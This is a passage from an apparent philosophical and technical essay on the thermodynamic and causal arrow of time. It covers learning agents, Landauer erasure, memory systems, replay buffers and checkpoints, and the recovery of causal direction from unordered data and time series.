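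The direction of the model, however, is in the neuron's wiring, which runs from a copy of the action to a predicted sensation, and not in its settings. NOT is its own inverse, so the same function gives S from A and A from S. An engineer who trained the neuron to output the action records from the sensor records would also get a negative w. Milburn and colleagues trace the direction further back, to the hardware. An agent's model has to start from what its actuators can set and end with what its sensors can detect, and they hold that thermodynamics determines which devices are actuators and which are sensors.

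They also think that sensors alone would not be enough. On a Mars rover, for example, the readings from a light sensor and a temperature sensor would rise and fall together every day, but changes in one would not cause changes in the other.

### The hill in reverse

In the 2020 version, Milburn and Shrapnel also imagine the hill scene with time reversed. Sensors and actuators exchange roles, and the absorber beyond the hill becomes a source of high-energy particles. Every low-energy particle the agent sends out still comes back, and occasionally a high-energy one arrives from beyond the hill. They conclude that the correlation the agent has learned is unchanged, so they speculate that no agent could learn the global direction of time. They leave this speculation out of the 2023 revision.

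Only half of the correlation is unchanged. In the reversed scene, high-energy particles arrive but the agent never sends one, so it has no evidence of what would happen if it did. The habitual presser's log had the same kind of gap. The speculation could still be right. An agent that received high-energy particles it had never sent would presumably conclude that something hot was behind the hill, which would not be strange in a world that runs forwards.

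An agent can't settle the matter from its own records, because it orders them by how they accumulate, and they accumulate in the direction in which entropy rises locally. In a companion paper, the same three people (Evans and colleagues) say that an agent needs an entropy gradient nearby but not throughout the universe.

### A hot body among cold ones

Rovelli's model of an agent, also from 2020, consists of a warm body, the "agent", and a colder "world" made of N parts. The agent has no sensors and doesn't learn. From time to time it interacts with a random part and passes it some heat. The parts share this heat among themselves well before the next interaction, so all N have the same energy before each interaction, and just afterwards one has more. The same large-scale past can therefore lead to any of N large-scale futures, and Rovelli counts this as a choice.

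Let T be the agent's temperature, T₀ the world's temperature and C the agent's heat capacity. Let t be the average time between interactions, and τ the much longer time that the agent takes to cool. The heat passed on in one interaction is then

Q = C T t/τ

The world gains entropy Q/T₀ and the agent loses Q/T. Picking out one of N parts produces log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli argues that this information has to come from somewhere, and that it can't exceed the total increase in entropy:

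log₂ N < C × (t/τ) × (T − T₀)/T₀

If the two temperatures are equal, the right-hand side is zero and no choice is possible. If instead the agent is at 310 kelvin, the world is at 290 kelvin and C × t/τ is 100 in units of Boltzmann's constant, the limit is 6.9 bits, which allows a choice among 119 alternatives.

This figure is too high because the formula for Q is for an agent cooling towards absolute zero. A warm body cools towards the temperature of its surroundings, so Q should be C × (T − T₀) × t/τ. This reduces the limit to 0.44 bits, or 0.64 if we strictly count a bit as 0.69 units of entropy. Both are below the one bit needed to choose between two alternatives. The correction matters only for microscopic agents. For a gram of water at the same temperatures, with t/τ at one hundredth, the corrected limit is around 10¹⁹ bits. For people and computers, then, the bound rules out almost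 nothing except acting with no temperature difference.

### Does the hot body choose?

A hot pebble that fell at random into one of N buckets of cold water would meet all the model's requirements, without comparing the buckets or having a reason to prefer one. Rovelli acknowledges that real agents calculate, but he argues that calculation, quantum chance and thermal fluctuations are physically equivalent, since in each case a large-scale description leaves out whatever settled the outcome.

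But he makes an exception for a computer playing chess. Its moves follow from rules, so a large-scale description that includes its software already determines the move, and in his words "there is no entropy production in the choice". The chip still produces heat, but for other reasons. This exception covers the most obvious kind of choosing, which is working out the results of several moves and picking the best. Most planning programs are like the chess computer. Even when they try actions at random, their random numbers usually come from a formula whose starting value fixes the whole sequence.

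Rovelli later claims that choosing always gives off heat. Given the chess computer, that claim should be limited to agents whose choices can't be predicted from their large-scale state.

Even an unpredictable selection doesn't need entropy to grow. The random walk on a ring selects one of three positions at every step, yet the entropy of the position never changes if every starting position is equally likely. That walk has no direction in time. So the growth of entropy explains why alternatives branch towards the future and not the past, which was Rovelli's main aim. But it doesn't explain how there can be alternatives, and "choice" is too strong a word for what his hot body does.

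### Does learning have to give off heat?

The 2020 version lists dissipative learning hardware among the defining features of a causal agent, so Milburn and Shrapnel can't show that an agent must dissipate energy just by describing one that does. They and Evans give separate arguments for that requirement.

Suppose a machine learns to sort pictures of sheep from pictures of goats. Before training it gets half of them wrong, and afterwards almost none. Milburn and colleagues say that the entropy of its output has fallen, so the entropy of its surroundings must have risen. But if half the pictures show sheep, half the labels will be "sheep" even after perfect training, so the entropy of the labels is the same as before. Training has reduced the uncertainty about whether a label matches its picture. In Ebtekar and Hutter's toy world, a fully reversible operation made a blank memory match a position.

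They also argue that a machine that minimises its errors thereby minimises the energy it uses. Their equation doesn't support this in general. It relates the change in the output device's average energy to the change in error, and the sign of that relation depends on the correct answer. If the correct output is the device's high-energy state, learning to produce it raises the average energy.

Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, give another reason for doubt. They calculated the highest rate at which an agent could extract useful energy from an environment that responds to its actions. An agent that only processes a fixed sequence of symbols must predict well to be efficient. But when an agent's actions influence what it receives next, predicting as well as possible is generally inefficient, and the most efficient agents have to balance prediction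 against forgetting.

The argument from the weights is stronger. Machines that start training with widely different weights finish with nearly the same ones. Reversible laws never merge two different states into one, so the information about each machine's starting weights must end up outside them.

Lopez-Pastor and Marquardt (2021), in *Self-learning Machines based on Hamiltonian Echo Backpropagation*, show how little of the learning process this affects. They designed a machine that learns from labelled examples and whose core obeys time-reversible laws. Their simplest illustration uses two electrically charged balls:

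1. Launch the first ball at a velocity that represents the input. It passes the second ball, which can slide along a rail, and the second ball's position affects where the first one goes.
2. Reverse both velocities, and adjust the first ball slightly according to how far it was from the desired result.
3. The first ball retraces its path almost exactly and pushes the second ball again. The two pushes leave the second ball with a small momentum, which points in the direction that would reduce the error.
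4. Friction brings the second ball to rest in a new position, which is the updated setting.

Only the last step involves dissipation. Lopez-Pastor and Marquardt say they need it because this kind of learning is "contractive", meaning it brings different settings together. In the other steps, unwanted friction would spoil the learning. This counts against the claim by Evans and colleagues that noise is essential to learning machines and that less noise means slower learning. Their claim is true of their own design, in which random jostling has to push a switch over a barrier, but not of learning machines in general.

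Observing before acting doesn't have to generate heat either. *Time-ordered free energy in correlated quantum systems* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that draws energy from a series of systems and can base each action only on what it has already observed. If the systems alternate between 0 and 1, for example, an agent that remembers the last one can extract up to about 0.7 kT from the next, while an agent without a memory gets nothing. An agent that has to act as it goes extracts less energy than an ideal one that could process the whole series at once, but only if the series has quantum correlations. The paper also shows that the agent can update its memory almost reversibly. However, it assumes that the agent observes before it acts, so it doesn't explain why events happen in that order.

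Dissipation seems necessary for less than one might infer from these models. It isn't needed for predicting, comparing a prediction with the result, or choosing by a rule. Whenever the machine learns, something has to absorb the differences between the old settings, but that need not be friction. As Lopez-Pastor and Marquardt point out, engineers can always make a process that merges states part of a larger reversible process, where extra variables keep the differences. For a machine that goes on learning, each update would need new variables that start out blank. The machine would then run without friction but still have a direction in time, because it would use up blank variables.

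That direction would belong to the machine, not to what it is learning about. Rovelli's *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) describes a similar case, in which an observer uses up an entropy gradient while watching a universe at equilibrium.

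## Do a program's records point to the past as footprints do?

A machine that keeps learning uses up blank memory, and it usually gets more by erasing old memory. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasure must release a minimum amount of heat. Suppose a bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a machine resets it to 0 in either case. The bit's two possible states become one. Reversible laws never merge states, so the difference between the two must pass into the surroundings, which receive at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. At room temperature, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Experimenters have demonstrated the principle with a trapped colloidal particle, among other systems, according to *Verification of Information Thermodynamics in a Trapped Ion System*.

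*Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?* (Maroney 2007) rejects two arguments that thermodynamics determines which way a computer's memory must point. Stephen Hawking argued that total entropy rises whenever a computer records something, so in a universe where entropy fell, "computer memories will work backward". The physicist Lawrence Schulman compared the parts of a computer with features of our sense of time, then used Landauer's principle to conclude that a computer has no independent arrow of time.

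### Reversing the film twice

Maroney grants that a computation run backwards is generally not a computation. NOT swaps 0 and 1, and a reversed film of it shows NOT again. But a reset turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so a reversed film of it shows a 0 that sometimes stays 0 and sometimes becomes 1, and no logical rule determines which. Keeping the old value in a second bit makes the operation on the pair reversible, but in reverse it still imitates the unpredictable change and not a reset.

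So computation may well have a direction. Maroney asks whether this has to be the direction in which entropy rises, and he shows in four steps that it doesn't. A single molecule in a box divided by a partition can illustrate these steps. The molecule represents 0 when it is on the left and 1 when it is on the right.

1. In our universe, a computer resets the bit. It removes the partition, a piston pushes the molecule to the left, and heat flows out.
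2. Play a film of this in reverse. It shows a universe with falling entropy, in which the molecule starts on the left and may end up on either side. This is no longer a reset.
3. Back in our universe, build a device that changes the bit in the way the reversed film showed. This is easy: start with the molecule on the left, take out the partition, wait, and put it back.
4. Play a film of *that* device in reverse. The molecule starts on either side, the partition comes out and goes back in, and the molecule always ends up on the left. This is a reset, and it takes place in a universe with falling entropy.

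The same trick works for a whole program. If we build the reverse of every operation, link these reverses in the opposite order and play the film backwards, we see the original operations in their original order.

The reset in the last step gives off no heat, which seems to break Landauer's principle. Maroney answers that the principle is a theorem whose proof assumes the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium, with no hidden correlations with the bit. Where entropy falls, these conditions hold at the end of an operation instead, and the same proof shows that a reset gives off *at most* kT ln 2 of heat. Schulman's argument therefore assumes rising entropy to show that computers must follow it.

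*Disentangling Brillouin's Negentropy Law of Information and Landauer's Law on Data Erasure* makes a related criticism, that information loss is a difference between two states, whereas thermodynamic irreversibility is a property of the path between them. Maroney's example is a glass of water, which can come after a glass with an ice cube in it, or before it if there is a freezer nearby. We can't tell the direction of time from the two states alone, but we can from watching the ice melt.

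Maroney concludes that if our sense of time's direction has to follow entropy, computational states alone can't determine it, and the link must come from something else, such as the chemistry that keeps the brain far from equilibrium. If computational states alone do determine it, then it is logically independent of entropy. In that second case, if a computation included both a machine learner and the simulated world it learns about, the learner would end up with the same causal model in either universe, because the same logical states could follow one another in the same order in both.

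### Possible, but is it likely?

A computer might be possible in both universes but far more likely in one. In a second argument along these lines, Hawking reasoned that if low entropy lay in the future, a computer's memory would match its surroundings better at early times than at late ones, so the computer would remember the future.

Maroney replies that gaining information is not the same as raising entropy. Suppose a memory is blank and a position has one of three equally likely values, so there are three possible combinations. There are still three after a machine copies the position into the memory, and three after it erases the copy by comparing it with the original. Counting states therefore gives no reason to expect machines that gain information about their surroundings more often than machines that lose it.

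A better reason is that two systems that start out independent and never interact, even indirectly, can't come to match. Maroney accepts this but doubts that it settles the matter, because hidden correlations build up everywhere as entropy rises and might surface later. Ebtekar and Hutter's toy worlds have records only of the past. Hidden correlations can't surface there, because used dice never affect anything visible again. Maroney's own definition of a universe with rising entropy includes much the same assumption, so he seems too pessimistic on this point. But the assumption is about independence, and counting entropy can't replace it, which supports his main argument.

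### A beach, a cave and a computer

*Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law* (Wolpert and Kipper, 2024) defines a memory system as anything whose present state carries information about the rest of the world at some other time, past or future, and distinguishes three types.

A Type-1 memory is informative by itself. Someone who has an old photograph can learn about the past from it without examining anything else.

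A Type-2 memory is informative only to someone who also knows something about the present state of the world around it. Wolpert and Kipper's example is one part of a computer's working memory (RAM), considered together with the running program. Suppose a register holds the number 5. We can't infer anything about the other registers from that alone. But if we know that the program copied register B into this one this morning and will copy this one into register C tonight, we can infer that B held 5 this morning and that C will hold 5 tonight. A Type-2 memory can therefore give information about both the past and the future. Wolpert and Kipper also count climate predictions as Type-2.

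A Type-3 memory is a Type-1 memory that relies on a ready state, and Wolpert and Kipper know of no other kind of Type-1 memory that is accurate and detailed. The photograph is an example, since the film was blank before the exposure. In their fullest example, a beach is in some ordinary condition on Monday, the tide smooths it on Tuesday, and on Wednesday it has a single line of footprints. If we know that the sand was smooth on Tuesday, the footprints show that someone has walked there since, and where. We can infer that it was smooth without having seen it, because the tide will smooth a beach in any ordinary condition, and Wednesday's sand gives us no reason to think that Monday's beach had, say, a pit tens of metres deep.

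The tide gives this memory its direction in time. It leaves the sand smooth whatever marks were there before, so the differences between those possible marks have to go into the waves, and total entropy rises. A footprint of next week's walker would require a process that guaranteed smooth sand *after* the walk, as the tide does before it. Wolpert and Kipper can't think of one, though they admit they have no proof that it is impossible.

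The ready state has to be predictable, but it doesn't have to have low entropy. In another of their examples, stones on the floor of a cave spell out "Help!". The ready state is a random, high-entropy scatter of stones that fell from the roof. Because falling stones don't spell words, we infer that a person came later.

Wolpert and Kipper classify a flash drive as Type-3, because an electronic circuit wipes it to all zeros before use. The type depends on how someone uses the memory, not on whether the hardware is RAM or a flash drive. If a program clears a register and lets a sensor write to it, the register is then the same kind of record as the beach. The same register can also hold a number in a simulation whose rules we know, and we can then use that number to work out the simulation's future.

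### Whose entropy has to rise?

Albert and Loewer also rely on ready states. Wolpert and Kipper are sympathetic to their account but find that it doesn't explain why low entropy at the beginning of the universe makes it likely that a given recording device was ready. Albert's illustration is half-melted ice, and Loewer's is a tree of histories that branches towards the future. Both fit systems whose own entropy is rising.

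Most of the things we have records of do not steadily increase in entropy. We can know far more about the weather five weeks ago than about the weather five weeks from now, yet the weather's entropy stays roughly the same because the Earth takes in sunlight and radiates waste heat. Wiping a flash drive lowers its entropy. Loewer sometimes limits his claim to nearly isolated systems, but this excludes almost everything on Earth. Wolpert and Kipper instead require the total entropy of the memory and its surroundings to rise only in the process that prepares the memory.

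This repairs Albert's account more than it replaces it. In his billiard example, the table is frictionless and the argument doesn't depend on the entropy of the balls. He needed a reason to expect ready states, and the tide is a good example of such a reason.

Nobody prepares most natural traces on purpose, so it is worth asking why there are so many. Rovelli (2022), in *Memory and Entropy*, imagines heavy balls bouncing around a room where pendulums hang almost still. If one pendulum is swinging widely, a ball must have hit it recently. This works on three conditions:

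- The balls have more energy on average than the pendulums.
- Collisions are rare enough for this difference to last.
- Friction takes a while to stop a swinging pendulum.

If the average energies were equal, a ball would be as likely to take energy from a pendulum as to give it some, so we could infer nothing about the past from the pendulum's swing. Meteorites and the moon's surface meet the same conditions, and a crater lasts much longer than a swing.

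Rovelli concludes that the information in traces can only come from an increase in entropy. This seems right for pendulums and craters but too strong in general, since a reversible operation can copy a value into a blank memory without increasing entropy. In that case, the low entropy was in the blank memory. Parrondo (2026), in *Is entropy objective?*, points out that the connection between traces and rising entropy is still controversial.

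### A turnstile that counts the future

Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, try to show that even a memory that never gives off heat must follow the growth of entropy. They imagine a sealed box with two chambers and most of the gas in the left one. A frictionless turnstile in the gap between the chambers moves forward one position when a particle passes to the right and back one position when a particle passes to the left.

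Suppose the turnstile starts at position 40, is now at 65 and will end at 90. We can subtract 40 from 65 to find that a net 25 particles have crossed, and 65 from 90 to find that a net 25 will cross. Both answers are correct, so why is the turnstile a memory only of the past?

Mlodinow and Brun answer that a memory has to work for more than one possible history. They compare a device that fails this test to a camera that needs a different chip for every scene. If we shift the particles slightly at the start and leave the turnstile at 40, a different number may cross, perhaps 23. The turnstile will then end at 63, and subtracting 40 still gives the right answer. If we instead shift the particles slightly at the end, leave the turnstile at 90 and run the laws backwards, the particles will not gather on the left again, because only an extremely precise arrangement would lead back there. Mlodinow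 and Brun therefore find no family of similar histories in which the turnstile works as a memory of the future and entropy still rises.

The physicist Lorenzo Maccone was not yet persuaded. He told the magazine Physics he suspected they were "introducing surreptitiously an arrow of time" by letting the memory track the gas in only one direction (*Why We Can't Remember the Future*, 2014).

He has a point, because the turnstile counts correctly even after we shift the particles at the end. Every crossing still moves it one position. Mlodinow and Brun exclude the altered histories because they lack a low-entropy beginning. They are open about this, since one of their conditions for a memory is that the arrow of time should survive small disturbances. Their argument shows that memory follows the entropy gradient if we consider only histories that have one, but it doesn't show why we should consider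 only those histories.

The test is still useful because it separates records from coincidences. Suppose someone calculates in advance how the gas will behave and builds a meter that displays the right count at every moment without touching the gas. The meter and the turnstile agree. But if we shift a few particles, only the turnstile will still be right.

Mlodinow and Brun also show that a memory need not start out blank, so no erasure is necessary. Suppose four bits start as 1011 and the data are 0110. Exclusive-or combines them into 1101, and combining this with 1011 again gives back 0110. But whoever reads the memory has to know that the bits started as 1011, which raises Albert's regress of ready states again.

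### A robot with a queue of pictures

*The Physics of 'Now'* (Hartle, 2005) describes a robot whose memory is close to that of a simple program. The robot has a row of registers, each holding one picture of its surroundings. At regular intervals it deletes the picture in the last register, moves each remaining picture to the next register, and puts a new picture in the first. One process uses all the pictures to update a simplified model of the surroundings, and another uses this model and the newest picture to decide what to do.

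Hartle allows records of the future, such as a table of coming eclipses. But the robot would have to calculate such a table, whereas its pictures come straight from a camera. Hartle gives two reasons why the robot can't have pictures of the future. Its camera receives only light that left its source earlier, and deleting the last picture raises entropy. To make the robot and what it sees run backwards for a day, someone would have to reverse the motion of every molecule and photon within about 20 billion kilometres.

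Maroney shows that the heat released by deletion doesn't prove that *every* possible computer must run in the direction of increasing entropy. But Hartle's conclusion stands, because he is asking what anyone could build in our universe, where the assumptions behind Landauer's principle hold.

Hartle also describes a variant, the "Always Behind" robot, which bases its decisions on an older picture instead of the newest. If it takes a picture every second and uses the one from five seconds ago, then at noon it acts on the scene at 11:59:55, although its registers already hold five newer pictures. Hartle suggests that this robot remembers its own future, or has premonitions. This doesn't conflict with physics, since every picture shows something that happened before the camera took it, but the design is poor for most purposes. A frog, for example, needs to know where a fly is now.

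### Three orders in one program

Software allows much more rearrangement than this. Many programs learn from a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the learner usually draws at random. Engineers also save checkpoints, copies of a program's state that they can restore later. We therefore have to distinguish the order in which the hardware writes the states, their order in the log, and the simulated time they describe. The table shows how these can differ for a simulated lamp with steps numbered 0 to 3.

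| Case | Order of physical writing | Log order | Simulated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Learner draws from the run at random | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 0, 3, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Program computes the run backwards | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Program returns to a checkpoint at step 1 and acts differently | 0, 1, 2, 3, then new versions of 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0, 1, then two versions of 2 and 3 |

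Physically, writing a record is like leaving a footprint in all four cases. Overwriting a memory cell merges its possible old states into one new state, as the tide smooths away whatever marks were in the sand. The cell's voltage then depends on an earlier signal and never on a later one.

The order of a log has no such link to physics. Shuffling a buffer doesn't change what each entry is about, and an entry that contains a state, an action and the next state still shows which state came first if its labels survive. (What a learner can infer from a log in reverse order is a statistical question.) A footprint is harder to rearrange, and its blurred edges give some idea of its age. A copied file is identical to the original, and its date is data that another program can change. But some physical traces don't show their age either. Mlodinow and Brun mention the tracks that fast particles leave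 in mica, which show a particle's direction but generally not when it passed.

Restoring a checkpoint changes the program's state without taking the hardware back in time. If an engineer restores Monday's checkpoint on Wednesday, the program's state contains no trace of Tuesday, but the restoration is a series of physical writes that give off heat. By Landauer's principle, overwriting one gigabyte of random data that has no other copy releases at least 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, and real chips release far more.

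A note kept outside the checkpoint can describe the simulated future. Suppose a player walks into an ambush in a computer game and reloads an earlier save. The player now remembers an ambush that lies ahead of the character. Some planning programs do something similar at every move. They save the simulated state, try an action, go back and try another. In hardware time, the result of each trial is an ordinary record of the past. As information about the next run, it is a Type-2 memory, because it is reliable only for someone who knows the game's rules and the state of the save. Like the meter that doesn't touch the gas, it may be wrong as soon as something changes.

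### Simulated time against hardware time

When a simulation runs backwards, an agent's actions can affect a state that is computed later but comes earlier in simulated time. The toggle lamp's rule, for example, is the same in both directions. Suppose a program starts with the lamp on at step 3, lets an agent choose whether there is a press between steps 2 and 3, and computes step 2 from that choice. The agent has information about step 3, and its choice determines the lamp's state at step 2.

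This agent is in the same position as Price's creatures that remember our future. But events on the hardware happen in the usual order, with the agent receiving an input and then affecting what the program computes next. We could reverse the step numbers and call it an ordinary run. So the agent's orientation follows the order of computation, not the step numbers.

The numbers are less arbitrary in a simulated world with an entropy gradient. Suppose a program simulates gas spreading out from one half of a box. If the program uses exact whole-number arithmetic and a reversible rule, reversing every velocity partway through makes the gas return to its original half. The chip still gives off heat as this happens, so entropy falls in the simulation while it rises in the hardware.

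An agent's records during the gas's return would depend on where its memory is. If its memory is outside the simulated physics, as in most game-playing programs, the agent would record the return in the usual way, so it would have records of the spread-out gas but none yet of the gas back in its half.

An agent made of simulated particles, by contrast, would pass through its earlier states in the opposite order during the return, with every velocity reversed. At each stage, its memory would contain records of the gas when it was more concentrated, a stage of the return that the chip has not computed yet. Its orientation in time would follow the simulated gradient, unaffected by the chip's heat.

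### Can a program check its own log?

All of this assumes that the records are genuine. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025) point out in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law* that our reasons for thinking so are circular. We trust a laboratory notebook because rising entropy makes records reliable, but our evidence that entropy rises comes from such notebooks.

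The circle matters because there is a serious argument that our records are not evidence about the past. If all we know is that entropy is low now, then it was most probably higher a moment ago, as with the half-melted ice cube. Our memories would then result from a random fluctuation. Physicists call a mind that formed this way a Boltzmann brain. But the argument relies on laws of physics that people learned from records, so if we accept its conclusion, we lose our reason to believe its premises.

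Wolpert and colleagues argue that we have to assume from the start that our records are reliable, and they don't try to prove it. If we make that assumption, the evidence supports the known laws of physics and counts against our being Boltzmann brains. Without it, we have no evidence for the laws, and so no argument that we are Boltzmann brains either. Data from a single moment can't settle the matter, because laws relate states at different times.

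The contradiction also doesn't rule out every version of the hypothesis. If entropy had reached its minimum by chance in the year 1000, every laboratory notebook would be reliable, because they were all written later, but apparent traces of ancient Rome would be accidents. Wolpert and colleagues note that the Past Hypothesis has the same form, with the Big Bang in place of the year 1000. They think we prefer it only because we trust our astronomical observations.

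Wolpert and Kipper add that consistent reasoners should take into account both the low entropy at the Big Bang and the entropy now. On some assumptions, this implies that entropy was slightly higher just before the present than it is now. They expect the effect to be negligible in a universe as large as ours, but had not calculated it.

A program that has only its log is in a similar position. A time stamp or a checksum is also part of the machine's present state, and it is evidence about the past only if the process that produced it was reliable. In software, that evidence is likely to be wrong because of editing, not a random fluctuation. In the beach example, Wolpert and Kipper have to assume that powerful aliens did not arrange the sand to look as if someone had walked there. That assumption is safe for beaches, but any developer can write a log of a thousand button presses that never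 happened.

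## Can the direction from cause to effect be learned from data without time stamps?

Suppose the lamp log has lost its time stamps. Each entry holds two states of the lamp and a note of whether anybody pressed the button between them, but nothing marks which state came first. Researchers in causal discovery try to recover causal graphs from tables like this. Their standard methods don't use time stamps. They test which variables are independent of each other, because two causes of one effect leave a different pattern in the data than two effects of one cause.

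### Which arrows leave a pattern

With only two variables, these tests can't find a direction, since either arrow fits the data. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, worked out which larger graphs have the same problem. They compare four graphs:

- a → b → c
- a ← b ← c
- a ← b → c
- a → b ← c

In the chains a → b → c and c → b → a, and in the graph where b is a common cause of a and c, a and c are correlated but become independent once we know b. Bayes' rule converts the probabilities for any of these three graphs into probabilities for the others, so no amount of data on a, b and c can distinguish them. If b is a common effect of a and c, then a and c are independent until we know b, and then they usually become dependent.

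By Verma and Pearl's general theorem, two graphs fit the same distributions if and only if they link the same pairs of variables, ignoring direction, and have the same "v-structures", which are places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. Such graphs are called Markov equivalent, and *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) still states the theorem in this form. A v-structure can also determine the direction of other links. If a and c both point at b, and b is linked to d but a and c are not, the link must run from b to d, because the opposite arrow would create a v-structure that the data don't show.

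### The lamp log in any order

Suppose one fair coin decides whether the lamp starts on, and another decides whether somebody presses the button. Then s and a are independent, and the lamp ends up on in three of the four equally likely cases. Among the entries where it does:

P(s = 1 | s' = 1, a = 0) = 1

P(s = 1 | s' = 1, a = 1) = ½

If the lamp ended up on (s') and nobody pressed (a), it must have been on already (s). So s and a are independent overall but dependent given s', which identifies s' as their common effect. This works with the entries in any order and with meaningless column names, as long as the three values in each entry stay together.

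The test shows only that s' does not cause s or a. Verma and Pearl also consider unrecorded variables, and an unrecorded common cause of a and s' could produce the same pattern as an arrow from a to s'. We can rule out such a cause here because we know a coin decided the presses.

Suppose an engineer trains an ordinary predictor on the log in reverse, with s' as the current state and s as the next one. The predictor will learn the two probabilities above, which are correct as evidence about the earlier state. But if a planner uses this predictor with the goal of having the lamp on in the "next" state, and the lamp is currently lit, it will compare 1 with ½ and choose not to press the button. In effect, it is trying to make the lamp have been on earlier. The lamp's earlier state doesn't depend on this choice, so P(s = 1 | do(a = 0)) is still ½.

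The planner does worse if its goal is darkness. Its predictor gives a ½ chance of darkness after a press and none otherwise, so the planner presses, which guarantees that the lamp stays on. Pressing is the only way to turn on a dark lamp, but a planner that sees one has no data about pressing, because the lamp never ends up off after a press.

An independence test could expose the mistake, but more reversed data would not. In the reversed file, presses are correlated with the "current" state and independent of the "next" one. We could try to explain this by supposing that someone watches the lamp, never presses when it is off, and presses two-thirds of the time when it is on. If a press then leaves the lamp on half the time, and the lamp never changes without a press, this explanation fits every number in the file.

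But the story requires a coincidence, because the watcher's habit must exactly cancel the effect of pressing on the next state. If the watcher pressed half the time when the lamp was on, the next state would be "on" in 60% of the entries without a press and 50% of those with one. Causal discovery usually relies on the assumption that such exact cancellations don't happen, which is called faithfulness. Verma and Pearl cite a proof by Spirtes and colleagues that these cancellations have probability zero on reasonable assumptions.

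Faithfulness fails for the presser who presses exactly when the lamp is on. Then s, a and s' are equal in every entry, and swapping the columns leaves the data unchanged, so no method could find a direction. Verma and Pearl's procedure wouldn't find any links either. It links two variables only if no conditioning on the other variables makes them independent, and here conditioning on the third variable always does.

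Occasional slips help a learner that already has time stamps, but they don't reveal which state came first. With slips, every pair of the three variables stays dependent whatever value the third takes, so there is no v-structure and all six possible orders fit the data.

The toggle lamp, by contrast, changes state at every press. If both coins are fair, any two of s, a and s' are independent and together determine the third, so a learner can't tell the start from the end. Suppose instead that the lamp starts on 80% of the time and someone presses 30% of the time. The lamp then ends up on in 80% of the entries without a press and 20% of those with one. The press is independent of the starting state but correlated with the final state, so a learner can tell which is which. The toggle's rule is the same in both directions of time, so this direction comes entirely from the inputs being independent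 of each other and unevenly distributed.

### Statistical time

Pearl and Verma use the term "statistical time" for any order of the variables that agrees with one of the simplest causal graphs that fit the data. This order need not match physical time, and it can depend on which variables we choose.

For example, let X be how far the water in a tank is above its average level, and Y how far the day's rainfall is above average. Each day the tank keeps half of the previous day's X and gains half of the previous day's Y, and there is a random disturbance e. The new day's rain, h, is unrelated to anything earlier:

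X(t+1) = ½X(t) + ½Y(t) + e

Y(t+1) = h

Suppose e and h are independent and have equal variance, and the process has been running for a long time. Given today's values, tomorrow's X and Y are uncorrelated. But given tomorrow's values, today's X and Y are negatively correlated, because a full tank tomorrow could come either from a full tank today or from heavy rain. This is again the pattern of a common effect, and statistical time runs in the same direction as clock time.

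We can also describe the same tank with X and a new variable, W = Y + X/5. Given today's values, tomorrow's X and W are correlated because e affects both. Given tomorrow's values, today's X and W are uncorrelated because the added X/5 exactly cancels the negative correlation. This change of variables reverses statistical time without changing the tank or the rain.

In *Reversing Statistical Time*, Markus (2000) asked Pearl how to find such variables. Pearl answered that one should choose them so that the noise terms are uncorrelated in the reverse direction. He still believed his "Temporal Bias Conjecture", which says that in most natural phenomena physical time agrees with at least one statistical time. A former student of his had tested it on economic data but had too little data for a clear result.

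Pearl and Verma suspected that the agreement comes from the variables people choose to name, perhaps because predicting the future helped our ancestors survive more than explaining the past did. That may be part of the reason, but W is also hard to hold fixed while X changes, besides being unfamiliar. Someone can pour water into the tank without changing the rain, but to change X while keeping W fixed, they would have to reduce the rainfall by exactly the right amount. X and Y correspond to things that can change separately, as Pearl's models require.

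### Time series with uneven noise

The time direction of a single series of numbers can be found because two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent. In 2009, Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing, Arthur Gretton and Bernhard Schölkopf studied series in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values plus independent noise. They proved that the reversed series has a model of the same kind only if the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Janzing's *On the entropy production of time series with unidirectional linearity* (2009) restates the theorem and connects it with physics.

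In the baker's map, which Ebtekar used in his model worlds, the vertical coordinate y behaves like such a series, with a coin toss as the noise:

y(t+1) = ½y(t) + (0 or ½)

The noise in the forward model is independent of y(t). In the backward direction, the best straight-line guess at y(t) is ¼ + ½y(t+1). If y(t+1) is 0.3, y(t) must have been 0.6, so the guess of 0.4 is too low by 0.2. If y(t+1) is 0.8, y(t) must also have been 0.6, so the guess of 0.65 is too high by 0.05. The backward model fails the independence test because y(t+1) determines each error, even though the errors are uncorrelated with y(t+1) over the whole series.

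Choosing whichever direction is easier to predict would give the wrong answer here. A nonlinear predictor could recover y(t) exactly from y(t+1), by doubling it and dropping the whole-number part, but could not predict y(t+1) exactly from y(t), because y(t+1) also depends on an unpredictable coin toss.

Peters and colleagues tried the method on 1,180 recordings of electrical activity in the brain. With cautious settings, it gave an answer for only about 47 of them (4%) and was right about 82% of the time. With less cautious settings, it gave more answers, and its accuracy fell but was still above chance. They got similar results on 200 series from fields such as finance, transport and crime.

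*Non-linear Causal Inference using Gaussianity Measures* (2014) uses the fact that the errors of a linear model look more like a bell curve when the series runs backwards. *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference* (2015) trains a classifier on 10,000 other series, without assuming any particular kind of model, and matches the best accuracy on the brain recordings, 82.66%. *The Arrow of Time in Multivariate Time Series* (2016) extends the theorem to several series at once, and again the direction can be found only if the noise is not Gaussian.

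### Films and text

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015) say in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law* that asymmetries like these can sometimes reveal whether a film is running backwards. But a learner could also tell forward films from reversed ones by relying on people's habits, such as their preference for walking forwards. It could then be very accurate without having learned what causes what.

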